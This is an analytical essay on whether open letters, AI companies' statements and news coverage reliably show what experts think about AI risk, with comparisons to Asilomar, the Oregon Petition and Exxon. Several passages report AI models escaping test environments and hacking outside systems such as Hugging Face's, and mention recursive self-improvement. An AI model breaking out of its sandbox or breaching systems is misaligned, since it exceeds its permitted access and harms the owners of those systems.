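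The celebrities' signatures are not evidence of expert opinion. Signers who weren't experts may still have helped the campaign, since they included political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, and a cause with support from both sides is harder to dismiss as partisan. A reader who wants to know what experts think has to look at which experts signed and ignore the total number of signatures.

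The heads of the leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement but not this one. They may have become less worried, but a simpler explanation is that endorsing a global priority committed them to little, while signing the new statement would have meant endorsing a ban on their companies' main goal. The difference between the two lists of signatories is therefore better evidence of what the companies were willing to give up than of how likely they thought extinction was.

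### A letter from inside the companies

The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) all work at companies that build the most advanced AI. They warn of "a real risk" that, once AI automates much of AI research, AI development will speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The first signers listed include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI unit and Thinking Machines, a smaller laboratory.

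The signers asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible. The drafters left out a demand for the slowdown itself, presumably to attract more names. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers and told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". Nolan calls the wording careful and slightly vague. Some of the press reported a demand for a slowdown. Euronews ran the headline *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026), and Information Age's *Superhuman AI agents are actively stealing your data* reports that over 1,250 "AI researchers" had "begged" for a slowdown.

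Personal comments on the statement's website show that people with different views signed it. Leo Gao of OpenAI sees "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Christian Ryan of Anthropic is concerned with the liberties of the free world and the prosperity of all. Will Yager, also of Anthropic, compares AI with splitting the atom and wants the world to take its time. David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs a nonprofit, told Nolan that many people were probably motivated by "a general sense of uneasiness". The statement also appeared just after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, so some signers may have been reacting to that week's news.

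A list of company staff has a big advantage over the earlier letters because we can estimate how many people could have signed it. Press reports in 2025 put OpenAI at about 3,000 employees, Anthropic at about 2,300, Google DeepMind at about 6,000 and Meta's superintelligence unit at just under 3,000. That makes about 14,300 people, not counting the smaller laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic were growing fast, so the total by July 2026 was probably higher.

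| Assumed number who could have signed | Share if 1,171 signed | Share if 1,300 signed |
|---|---|---|
| 14,300 | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| 20,000 | 5.9% | 6.5% |
| 30,000 | 3.9% | 4.3% |

My best guess would be the middle row, but the uncertainty is considerable.

Google and Meta together employ more than 250,000 people, and some signers may work on AI outside the two units counted here. The statement was also open to staff who don't do research, and its early signers include a chief strategy officer. Outsiders can't tell how many employees saw the link. The website lists signers with their employers, so a reader could at least compare the number of signers from each company with its headcount.

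Whichever row is nearest, the result is only a minimum estimate of support for the request. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that the letter showed "such strong consensus", but the number of names can't show that. For comparison, in November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Because over 90% of the staff signed, few employees' positions were left to guess, although some signers may have felt pressure to join in.

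Johnston was also impressed that rival companies agreed, but the signers are less separate than their employers' names suggest. Eleven of the first twenty people on the list work at OpenAI or used to, including Amodei and three other Anthropic co-founders. Former colleagues who have argued about AI for a decade provide fewer independent opinions than strangers at competing firms would. Signing also carried fairly little risk at companies whose own leaders had signed.

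### Four hundred scientists

The letter of October 2026 concerned models that had broken out of their test environments. Its signers wanted developers to isolate such models from outside networks and an international body to set standards and keep a registry of security incidents that would eventually be public. They also argued that voluntary commitments were not enough, according to the Reuters report *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

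Reports of the same letter gave different numbers of signers depending on when they were published, because the list kept growing. News.at's *Forscher fordern strengere Regulierung von KI-Modellen* (2026), from Austria, reported about 300 signers from 27 countries. Reuters reported about 400 from 34 countries, and CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* (2026) reported 420. A reader who saw all three might think that more than a thousand scientists had signed.

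None of these reports breaks the list of signers down by field. Riehl (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reports that David Lie, a signer and computer security professor at the University of Toronto, said the drafters had talked to people in both the AI and security communities. Yet News.at calls the signers AI researchers, and *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* (2026) calls all of them pioneers of the field. Security specialists are arguably better judges of whether a test environment is secure, so including them makes the letter better evidence on that question, though a less representative sample of AI researchers.

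Nearly 70 of the roughly 400 signers were Canadian, about one in six, which is far above Canada's share of the world's computer scientists. Hinton, Bengio and Lie all work in Canada, so the link to the letter probably spread through people they knew. When a list grows this way, who signs depends heavily on who started it.

LeCun didn't sign this letter either. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and had little to do with existential risk. The signers' view was similar, since they called the failures irresponsible by the ordinary standards of cybersecurity and said that better isolation could have prevented them. LeCun may have objected to the proposed regulator, the other signers or something else, so his absence doesn't show that experts disagree about whether the test environments were badly built. And because the letter was about cyberattacks, a signature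 on it is very little evidence of what the signer thinks about the risk of extinction.

### Common knowledge

Two of these letters had the stated aim of creating common knowledge, which has little to do with counting opinions. The Center for AI Safety wrote that its sentence was meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because he hoped it would establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination.

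Common knowledge is a state in which everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on. It matters when people would act only if they expected others to act too. Suppose that two AI companies must each choose whether to slow down or race, and that each gets these payoffs:

| | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Both companies do best if they both slow down. But a company that expects the other to slow down with probability p gets 3p on average from slowing down, and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from racing, so slowing down is better only if p is more than one half. Each company could want a joint slowdown and know that the other wants one, but still race because it doubts that the other trusts it. A public list of signatories that includes senior people from both companies can raise p for both, because each company knows that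 the other has seen the list.

An anonymous survey might show that 60% of researchers are worried, but it wouldn't show who they are, whether they would say so in public or whether a rival had read the results. A letter signed by 5% of the staff is a poor measure of their overall opinion, but it can still change what people expect of one another.

A list of signatures may not be enough to get companies to slow down. If a company gained 4 by racing while the other slowed down, it would do better to race whatever it expected the other to do, since 4p + (1 − p) is always more than 3p. Both companies could then race even with perfect common knowledge. To slow down together, they would need some way to check on each other and punish cheating, which is roughly what the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* want governments to help build.

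Letters can also correct mistaken beliefs about what colleagues think. Hendrycks told the New York Times that even people in AI wrongly believed only a handful of their colleagues were seriously worried, when many expressed such worries in private. A list of 350 names, many of them AI scientists, is enough to refute "only a handful", regardless of how many people didn't sign. Earlier letters had similar strengths and weaknesses, and for some of them there is better evidence of what experts thought.

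### Eleven biologists

In July 1974 the journal *Science* published a letter from the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues. They asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until the hazards had been assessed. The experiments included putting genes for antibiotic resistance into bacteria that didn't already have them, and joining DNA from tumour viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria.

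The letter had only eleven signatories, but it represented the field well. Scientists at a specialist conference the year before had voted to alert the US National Academy of Sciences to the danger, and the Academy had turned to Berg. As far as anyone knows, researchers around the world then respected the pause the letter called for. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California, and nearly all supported strict safety rules under which the work could resume. The few dissenters included James Watson, who had signed the letter.

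An outsider could have seen good signs from the start that the letter reflected expert opinion. The authors were leading figures in the field concerned, and they were asking for a halt to their own work. Berg had already postponed an experiment of this kind. The request was also precise enough that colleagues soon showed what they thought of it by complying or refusing. The letter was a good guide to expert opinion in 1974 but a poorer guide to the danger, which turned out to be much smaller than the authors had feared.

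Most signers of the 2023 pause letter were asking other people to stop, and the laboratories didn't stop. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* are more like Berg's group because they do the work themselves, but they haven't stopped either.

### Thirty-one thousand graduates

The Oregon Petition, launched in 1998 by a small private institute in Oregon, urged the US government to reject the Kyoto agreement on greenhouse gases. It stated that there was no convincing evidence that these gases were causing, or would cause, catastrophic heating of the atmosphere. The organisers eventually claimed that more than 31,000 American scientists had signed it, about 9,000 of them with doctorates.

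Anyone with a degree in science or a related subject could sign. Several million Americans were eligible, and well under 1% of them signed. By the organisers' count, only 39 signers were climatologists. Early lists included the name of a Spice Girl. The mailing came with a supporting letter from a former president of the National Academy of Sciences and an article laid out like one from the Academy's journal. The Academy publicly dissociated itself from the petition.

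In 2001 *Scientific American* randomly sampled 30 of the about 1,400 signers who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related science, and could identify 26 of them. Eleven still agreed with the petition, six said they wouldn't sign it again, three didn't remember it, one had died and five didn't reply.

Surveys gave a very different picture of the field. Doran and Zimmerman (2009) asked Earth scientists whether human activity was a significant contributor to changing global temperatures, and 82% of the 3,146 who answered said yes. So did 75 of the 77 climatologists who were actively publishing on climate change, which is the source of the 97% figure. That group is small, but later studies using other methods also found overwhelming agreement.

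The two results contradict each other less than they seem to, because the questions differ. A scientist could accept that people are warming the planet, doubt that the result would be catastrophic, and honestly sign the petition. Vague words such as "catastrophic" can attract signatures to a sceptical letter as easily as to a worried one. The petition was still a very poor guide to what climate scientists thought, and an outsider could tell that from the eligibility rule and the number of climatologists alone.

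### Two lists about COVID-19

In October 2020 three professors from Harvard, Oxford and Stanford published the Great Barrington Declaration. They argued that people at low risk from COVID-19 should live normally and build up immunity while governments protected the vulnerable. About ten days later, 80 researchers replied in *The Lancet* with the John Snow Memorandum, which called this approach a dangerous fallacy. Both lists of signatories grew into the thousands. The Declaration also collected hundreds of thousands of signatures from the public through an open website, and journalists found names such as "Dr Johnny Bananas" among its supposed medical experts.

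Ioannidis (2022), in *Citation impact and social media visibility of Great Barrington and John Snow signatories*, compared the people who had been the key signatories of each:

| | Great Barrington | John Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Key signatories | 47 | 34 |
| Among the most-cited scientists in their fields | 21 (45%) | 15 (44%) |
| Had a personal Twitter account, April 2021 | 19 | 34 |
| Had more than 50,000 followers, April 2021 | 3 | 10 |

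Ioannidis concluded that both lists contained many excellent scientists, and that the John Snow group's much stronger presence on social media may have made its view seem more dominant than it was. His warning about visibility is fair, but the drafters had picked the key signatories, so equal shares of eminent people don't show that the two views had equal support. Citations also don't measure knowledge of epidemics, and the key signatories came from 30 different fields. Some signatories may have gained social media followers because of the dispute. Ioannidis was a well-known critic of strict lockdowns, which is a reason to check his reasoning but not to dismiss his counts.

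The head of the World Health Organization and many public-health bodies rejected the idea of letting the virus spread, which suggests that the Memorandum was closer to the majority view. The two lists of signatures showed only that some eminent scientists were on each side. Learning the proportions would have required a survey of epidemiologists.

AI has also had opposing lists of signatories. In July 2023, seven weeks after the Statement on AI Risk, the British professional body for computing published a letter that called AI a force for good and denied that it was an existential threat to humanity. More than 1,300 people from universities, businesses and public bodies signed it, almost four times as many as had signed the Statement at its launch. But when AI Impacts surveyed researchers that October, about half gave extinction or something similar a chance of at least 5%.

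## What do statements by AI companies and their staff show?

AI companies employ many of the people who know the technology best, so a company's warning could be good evidence of what experts believe. But companies also want to sell products and influence laws, and a warning may help them do both.

### Why would a company warn about its own product?

Critics think these warnings are a business strategy. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who decided in December 1953 to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies do something new by talking up a future catastrophe, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and makes the companies look like the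 only people able to control their inventions. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a former Google employee, said in 2023 that the people issuing such warnings could pause the work themselves if they wanted to.

Elon Musk is the critics' best example because he signed the pause letter in March 2023 and founded an AI company, xAI, the same month. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic never signed the letter, so they broke no promise by continuing to develop AI.

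Kayser-Bril also points to timing. Official documents from 2016 and 2021 on the risks of AI didn't mention the collapse of society, but in September 2023 the president of the European Commission repeated the Statement on AI Risk and then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. This is weaker evidence, because ChatGPT came out in between and would have changed what officials worried about anyway. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, also put extra duties on the makers of the most powerful models.

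A related charge is that strict rules would protect the biggest companies. ifeng's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026) describes critics who argue that large firms have the money, computing power and lawyers to comply, while small competitors and open-source projects don't. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. That is better evidence than timing because it compares the company's public and private requests.

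Defenders reply that a company gains little by frightening its customers. Kayser-Bril concedes that even the nuclear industry always played down its dangers, which suggests that fear doesn't normally help sell a product. AI may be an exception, because if a company says its model can do the work of the company's own engineers, that is a reason both to worry about the model and to buy it.

The defenders have a better argument when they cite what people said before they had anything to sell, or when they didn't expect an audience. Altman said in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity. In May of that year he emailed Musk that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and suggested that someone other than Google should get there first. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit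 against OpenAI. It's hard to read as marketing, though it shows that Altman saw the danger as a reason to build the technology.

Staff also express more worry than their employers do. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed company and university researchers, most of whom considered the automation of AI research one of the worst risks. In July 2026 Altman told reporters that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest", while Leo Gao, who works for him, compared what was coming to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. If the companies were exaggerating the risks, one would expect their researchers to sound calmer than the official statements. But the researchers who speak up are probably the most worried.

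A person can believe a warning about AI and also profit from it, so an outsider has to ask whether the speaker would have made the same statement without believing it.

### Anthropic's call for a pause

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark. It discusses recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI can design and train its own successor without people. Favaro and Clark wrote that this could come sooner than most institutions are ready for, and that people might then lose control of AI. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and expected Anthropic to do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

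Anthropic had a lot to gain from attention that week. It had just filed confidential papers for a stock-market listing and had overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI laboratory, at $965 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). The evidence in the post would also have pleased investors. Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing more than 80% of the company's code. In a test of how much a model can speed up some training code, Claude's speed-up had risen from threefold to 52-fold in a year. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

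Favaro and Clark also included facts that an advertisement would have left out. They said that an eightfold rise in the code each engineer produced almost certainly overstated the real gain. In one chart, they showed 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had taken a wrong turn, and Claude suggested a better next step 64% of the time. They reported in a footnote that at 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been good, Claude did better only about 20% of the time.

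Anthropic risked almost nothing by promising to pause. The promise applies only if rivals in several countries stop too and everyone can check that they have, and the means of checking don't exist yet. A company that thought the danger was imaginary could make the same promise. In February, Anthropic had also dropped a firmer promise never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone".

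According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark said in May that there was a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. This was a slightly bigger risk to his reputation, because anyone will be able to check the outcome in January 2029. Even if a model does train its successor by then, that won't show that a catastrophe follows.

Some critics of the June post were less concerned with motives. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) treats the post as the 2023 pause campaign with better arguments, and notes that predictions of mass unemployment are hard to reconcile with a jobless rate of 4.3%. These are reasons to think that Anthropic is mistaken, but not that it is insincere.

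### An endorsement and a lawsuit

Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from AI company staff, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). Endorsing it committed the companies to little, because the letter doesn't ask anybody to slow down now. The endorsements also came a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, when any AI company would have wanted to look responsible.

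Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording. The letter and OpenAI's endorsement of it therefore don't count as two separate opinions, and the text may differ from what the staff would have written by themselves.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, publicly agreed with him that day. Six days later four paying AI subscribers sued the four companies. They argue that the rivals agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, so that subscribers would get less for their money (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs trace the alleged agreement to *Pacing the Frontier*.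 They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for rules.

The suit suggests another reason why a company might support a slowdown without being worried about AI. Building frontier models is very expensive, and competitors can all make more money if they agree to spend less. Antitrust law exists largely to prevent such agreements. This theory implies that the companies intend to slow down, whereas Kayser-Bril's implies that they are only talking about it, so evidence for either theory counts against the other.

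The statements also led to a lawsuit, and speaking despite a foreseen legal risk can be evidence that the speaker believes what he says. Amodei foresaw the risk, since his essay asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Lawyers had already raised the problem in public, for example in Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (June 2026). Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption, which exposed him to at least as much legal risk. The four men also annoyed President Donald Trump. He rejected the calls for regulation and has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), a version of the same news story.

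These risks make the September statements somewhat better evidence than the June post. They are still moderate evidence at most, because three of the four leaders were replying to Amodei and could see that they wouldn't be alone. Saying that AI is deadly now carries very little risk for the speaker. For example, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies governed its safety.

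### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Within about six weeks, Google DeepMind gave two different accounts of whether AI was speeding up the company's research. In October 2026, according to the news site Decrypt, the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress and credited the unusually high score of its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment. On 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent progress, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026).

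The accounts may be compatible. Google released three more Gemini 4 models after Argon, and Kavukcuoglu may have had those in mind. He also used the term more loosely than Favaro and Clark, who reserve it for AI that builds its successor without people. He meant AI that helps researchers design, train and debug new models. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu didn't claim the process runs by itself.

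Each account also suited its audience. Google's safety rules treat a large speed-up in research from AI as a reason for stronger safeguards, so finding none in a safety report was convenient. Kavukcuoglu gave his interview to the Financial Times, which investors read, in a year when Google's parent company planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, similarly accuses AI leaders in general of promising investors a messiah and warning Congress of Lucifer.

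Google had a motive for giving both accounts, so its interests don't show which one to believe. The safety report at least contains figures that outsiders can compare with next year's, unlike the phrase "a major factor". The share of code changes in which AI did most of the work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

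### Which acts would be hard to fake?

In 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published a report on how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* is about costly signals, which CSET defines as statements or actions whose sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price for backing down. It describes four kinds:

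- Tying hands means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test models before release.
- Sunk costs are built in from the start, as when a company pays for large testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due in the future, for instance through continuing checks on AI systems.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them over time. Research that makes models easier to interpret is an example, since it may also improve the product.

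CSET's definition is about whether someone will keep a promise, while Spence's test is about what they believe. Let *g* be what any company would gain from an act in publicity and goodwill, *c* what the act would cost, and *v* the value that a worried company would put on the danger it averts. A company that sees no danger will act if *g* > *c*, and a worried one will act if *g* + *v* > *c*. The act tells them apart only if

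$$g < c < g + v.$$

Warnings fail this test because *c* is close to zero. For many other acts *g* is larger than it looks, because a reputation for caution is evidently worth something to an AI company. *Decoding Intentions* praised Anthropic for holding back its first Claude model until another company had released something similar, and contrasted this with the rush that followed ChatGPT. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was on OpenAI's board, and the New York Times reported that Altman rebuked her over it because he thought the criticism would hurt the company.

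The value *v* can also be small even if a company's leaders are terrified. Favaro and Clark argue that a pause by one laboratory "accomplishes much less" than a joint one, because it only changes who is in front. If they are right, the fact that no leading company has paused alone is only weak evidence that the companies' leaders are insincere, though an insincere leader could make the same argument.

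| Act | Would a company that saw no danger do it? | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a warning | Yes, if the publicity helps | Often |
| Promise to pause if rivals verifiably pause | Yes, since the condition may never be met | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Pause some training after a security failure | Probably, to fix the fault and reassure customers | OpenAI and Anthropic, summer 2026 |
| Hold a finished model back from the public | Possibly, if the mystery attracts customers | Anthropic, April 2026 |
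| Give outside inspectors nearly the access staff have | Probably not | Anthropic offered it in September 2026 |
| Stop training stronger models while rivals continue | Almost certainly not | No leading company has done so |

The pauses in training were expensive. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and Anthropic for several, while both were reportedly preparing to list on the stock market at valuations around a trillion dollars. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. These acts are good evidence that both companies took the escapes seriously. They are much weaker evidence that either company expects AI to cause human extinction, since a company can stop work to fix a safety problem without expecting a catastrophe on that scale. Steven Adler, who used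 to work at OpenAI, called the pauses "a good first step" but wanted something more predictable than ad hoc decisions.

Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview in April is harder to judge. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the model was so good at hacking that Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, who could use it to repair their software. Two months later, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with extra safeguards. *AI's Brokenomics*, a hostile post in the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, accuses Amodei of selling models by scaremongering and treats Mythos as the high point of the technique.

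The same post describes what may have been a consequence of the warnings. A US government order concerning foreign nationals led Anthropic to disable its models for all customers, which the company says it did to ensure compliance. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the government's request. Officials may restrict a model if its developer tells them it is dangerous. If Amodei expected that, he risked more by giving the warnings than it appeared, which makes them better evidence that he meant them.

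Outside inspection would probably be the best signal available, because a company that was bluffing would risk being found out. In September Anthropic said it was willing to let independent evaluators examine its training and safety work over a long period, with access close to an employee's, and OpenAI said it would support similar reviews. But only days earlier Anthropic had declined to let a leading British safety institute test its latest model, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), although it promised "wide-ranging access" to a group that had reviewed the incidents at OpenAI. The offer's value depends on which evaluators are given access and what they are free to publish.

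Public commitments have turned out to be easy to break. Anthropic dropped its central safety pledge in February, and its valuation reached $965 billion within about three months. In CSET's sense, a commitment is costly because of the penalty for backing down. Anthropic's valuation might have been even higher if it had kept the pledge, but the penalty can't have been very large.

Anthropic has lost substantial business over a principle at least once. Drew (2026) reports in *AI Agenda* that in March the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and cut commercial ties after it refused to let the government use Claude for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. This shows that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes give up money for their beliefs, but in this case the beliefs were about how governments use AI. Individual researchers who resign in protest may give up more,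 relative to what they have, than any company has.

### What Exxon's scientists knew

Climate change provides the clearest case of a company whose public statements differed from what its own experts believed. In 2017 Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, then both at Harvard, published an analysis of 187 documents on climate change that Exxon, Mobil and the merged company ExxonMobil had produced between 1977 and 2014. They checked whether each kind of document acknowledged that climate change is real and that humans cause it.

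| Kind of document | Acknowledged human-caused climate change |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 83% |
| Internal documents | 80% |
| Advertorials (paid opinion pieces in the New York Times) | 12% |

Eighty-one percent of the advertorials expressed doubt. ExxonMobil accused Supran and Oreskes of cherry-picking. Critics also objected that many of the advertorials came from Mobil before the 1999 merger, while most of the research was Exxon's, so the contrast might partly have reflected differences between the two companies. Supran and Oreskes replied in 2020 with a larger set of documents and found that Exxon, Mobil and the merged company had each misled the public.

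In 2023 Supran, Oreskes and the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf compared every known projection of global warming that Exxon's and ExxonMobil's scientists had recorded between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average they forecast warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade. Their average skill score was 72%, where 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is no better than assuming that the temperature will stay the same. The scientists had also correctly dismissed the idea of a coming ice age, and had predicted that human-caused warming would first become detectable around 2000.

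The Exxon case doesn't directly support the conclusion that AI companies are also hiding what their experts think. Exxon denied a harm that its product caused, which was obviously in its interest. Readers could have expected such denials whatever the science showed, so Exxon's advertorials were almost worthless as evidence of expert opinion. AI companies warn of a harm, and it isn't obvious whether doing so serves their interests. The warnings may attract investors and burden small competitors, or they may bring lawsuits and government orders.

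An AI company would be the reverse of Exxon if its executives raised the alarm while its researchers were privately unworried. The interviews and staff comments suggest otherwise, but they cover only people who agreed to talk. Supran and Oreskes could compare Exxon's public and internal documents because journalists had obtained the internal ones. Nobody has published a comparable study of an AI company, and the emails from Musk's lawsuit are too few and too old to replace one. A study of AI companies' projections would be even harder. Temperature records revealed the difference between Exxon's science and its advertising within a few decades, but no such measurement exists for the risk of an AI catastrophe.

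The Exxon case is more relevant when an AI company says there is little to worry about. The company's interest is then as clear as Exxon's was, and a reassurance from its press office deserves about as much weight as an advertorial. Even so, outsiders could have learned what Exxon's scientists believed from their papers in peer-reviewed journals. DeepMind's safety report is closer to those papers than Kavukcuoglu's interview is, but Google decided what went into it, and it did not have to pass a journal's peer review.

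## What does media coverage show?

Most people learn about open letters and AI companies' safety reports from the news, so journalists and editors largely decide which experts the public hears. The amount of coverage a view gets depends partly on how many experts hold it and partly on factors unrelated to expert opinion.

### How a worry becomes news

Editors choose stories by their news values, qualities such as conflict, surprise, danger and famous names that make something seem worth reporting. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, the science writer Matthew Hutson says people are "naturally inclined to engage more with threatening news". In the same article, Nick Diakopoulos, who studies communication at Northwestern University, complains about the "Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI".

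An invented example shows what this can do. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 researchers expect AI to cause a catastrophe and that reporters interview them all. Half of the alarming interviews become stories, but only one in twenty of the reassuring ones do. Readers then see 25 alarming stories and about 48 reassuring ones. About a third of the coverage is alarming, although only 5% of the researchers are alarmed. In general,

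$$\frac{\text{alarming stories}}{\text{reassuring stories}} = \frac{\text{alarmed experts}}{\text{other experts}} \times \frac{\text{chance that an alarming interview runs}}{\text{chance that a reassuring one runs}}.$$

The last fraction changes with whatever else is in the news, and readers can't see it, so a growing share of alarming stories doesn't by itself show that more experts are alarmed.

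Famous names distort coverage in a similar way. Prince Harry's signature made the Statement on Superintelligence more newsworthy but added no evidence about expert opinion.

Reporters also rely heavily on companies. In *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, studied eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements and initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry and 17% from universities. A group writing in Tech Policy Press likewise found that people from the technology industry had a disproportionate influence on the New York Times's AI reporting from early 2024.

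Even the academics whom reporters quote often have company ties. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted how often 114 news outlets had mentioned each of the 150 most-cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States, up to September 2019. The 49 with industry affiliations had 18% of the citations but 65% of the news mentions. The ten most-mentioned people in each country got at least 70% of that country's mentions, while more than half of the 300 got none. It found no statistically significant relation between an academic's citation count and number of news mentions.

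These figures don't show that company ties cause the coverage. Companies were hiring well-known academics at the time, so some of these people may have been famous before they joined. But readers in that period mostly learned about a few dozen "AI experts" from the coverage, whatever other researchers thought.

Journalists told the Reuters Institute that they return to the same sources because finding a new one takes time and the new source may turn out to be dull. One British journalist said that "once you find somebody who has got a plausible manner" and speaks well, you tend to stick to them for too long. Reporters also take quotations from one another's articles, a practice one tabloid reporter described as "bridging the line with stealing". A researcher who appears in one article is therefore likely to appear in several more, and the extra articles add almost no information about what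 the field believes.

### How often the news mentions extinction

To measure which dangers of AI the press writes about, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*) collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from news outlets in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out the 16,312 articles that described at least one harm and to sort the harms into categories.

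| Kind of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential, such as extinction and loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

About 1,180 articles mentioned an existential risk, which is 7% of the articles about harms and less than 3% of all articles about AI.

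When the researchers checked 1,060 harms by hand, they found that the model had put about 15% of them in the wrong category. Such errors matter most for small categories, since a few job losses misclassified as existential harms could noticeably inflate the existential total. The researchers could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls, so the sample leans towards free websites. It includes only English-language articles and none from Latin America.

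Other research suggests that alarm didn't dominate. Rasmus Nielsen, who directed the Reuters Institute, reviewed the literature, citing works that include a review of 30 studies, and concluded that AI coverage was generally industry-led and positive (Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*). Most of this research predates ChatGPT, though, and British headlines from early 2023 were often sensational and tended to focus on warnings, according to an analysis that Freethink describes.

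Opinion pages may cover extinction no more than news pages do. In a sample of 74 Swedish articles on AI, many by academics, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that only a few academics raised existential risks. The politicians and campaign groups in the sample never wrote about long-term risks.

### The same experts in different newspapers

Allaham and colleagues also compared outlets by political leaning, using an independent website's ratings. Existential risk appeared in 9.1% of the harm articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. It was most common in Europe and the Middle East (9.0%), less common in North America (6.7%) and least common in Africa. The figure for right-leaning outlets in Oceania was 23.1%, but the sample contained very few of their articles.

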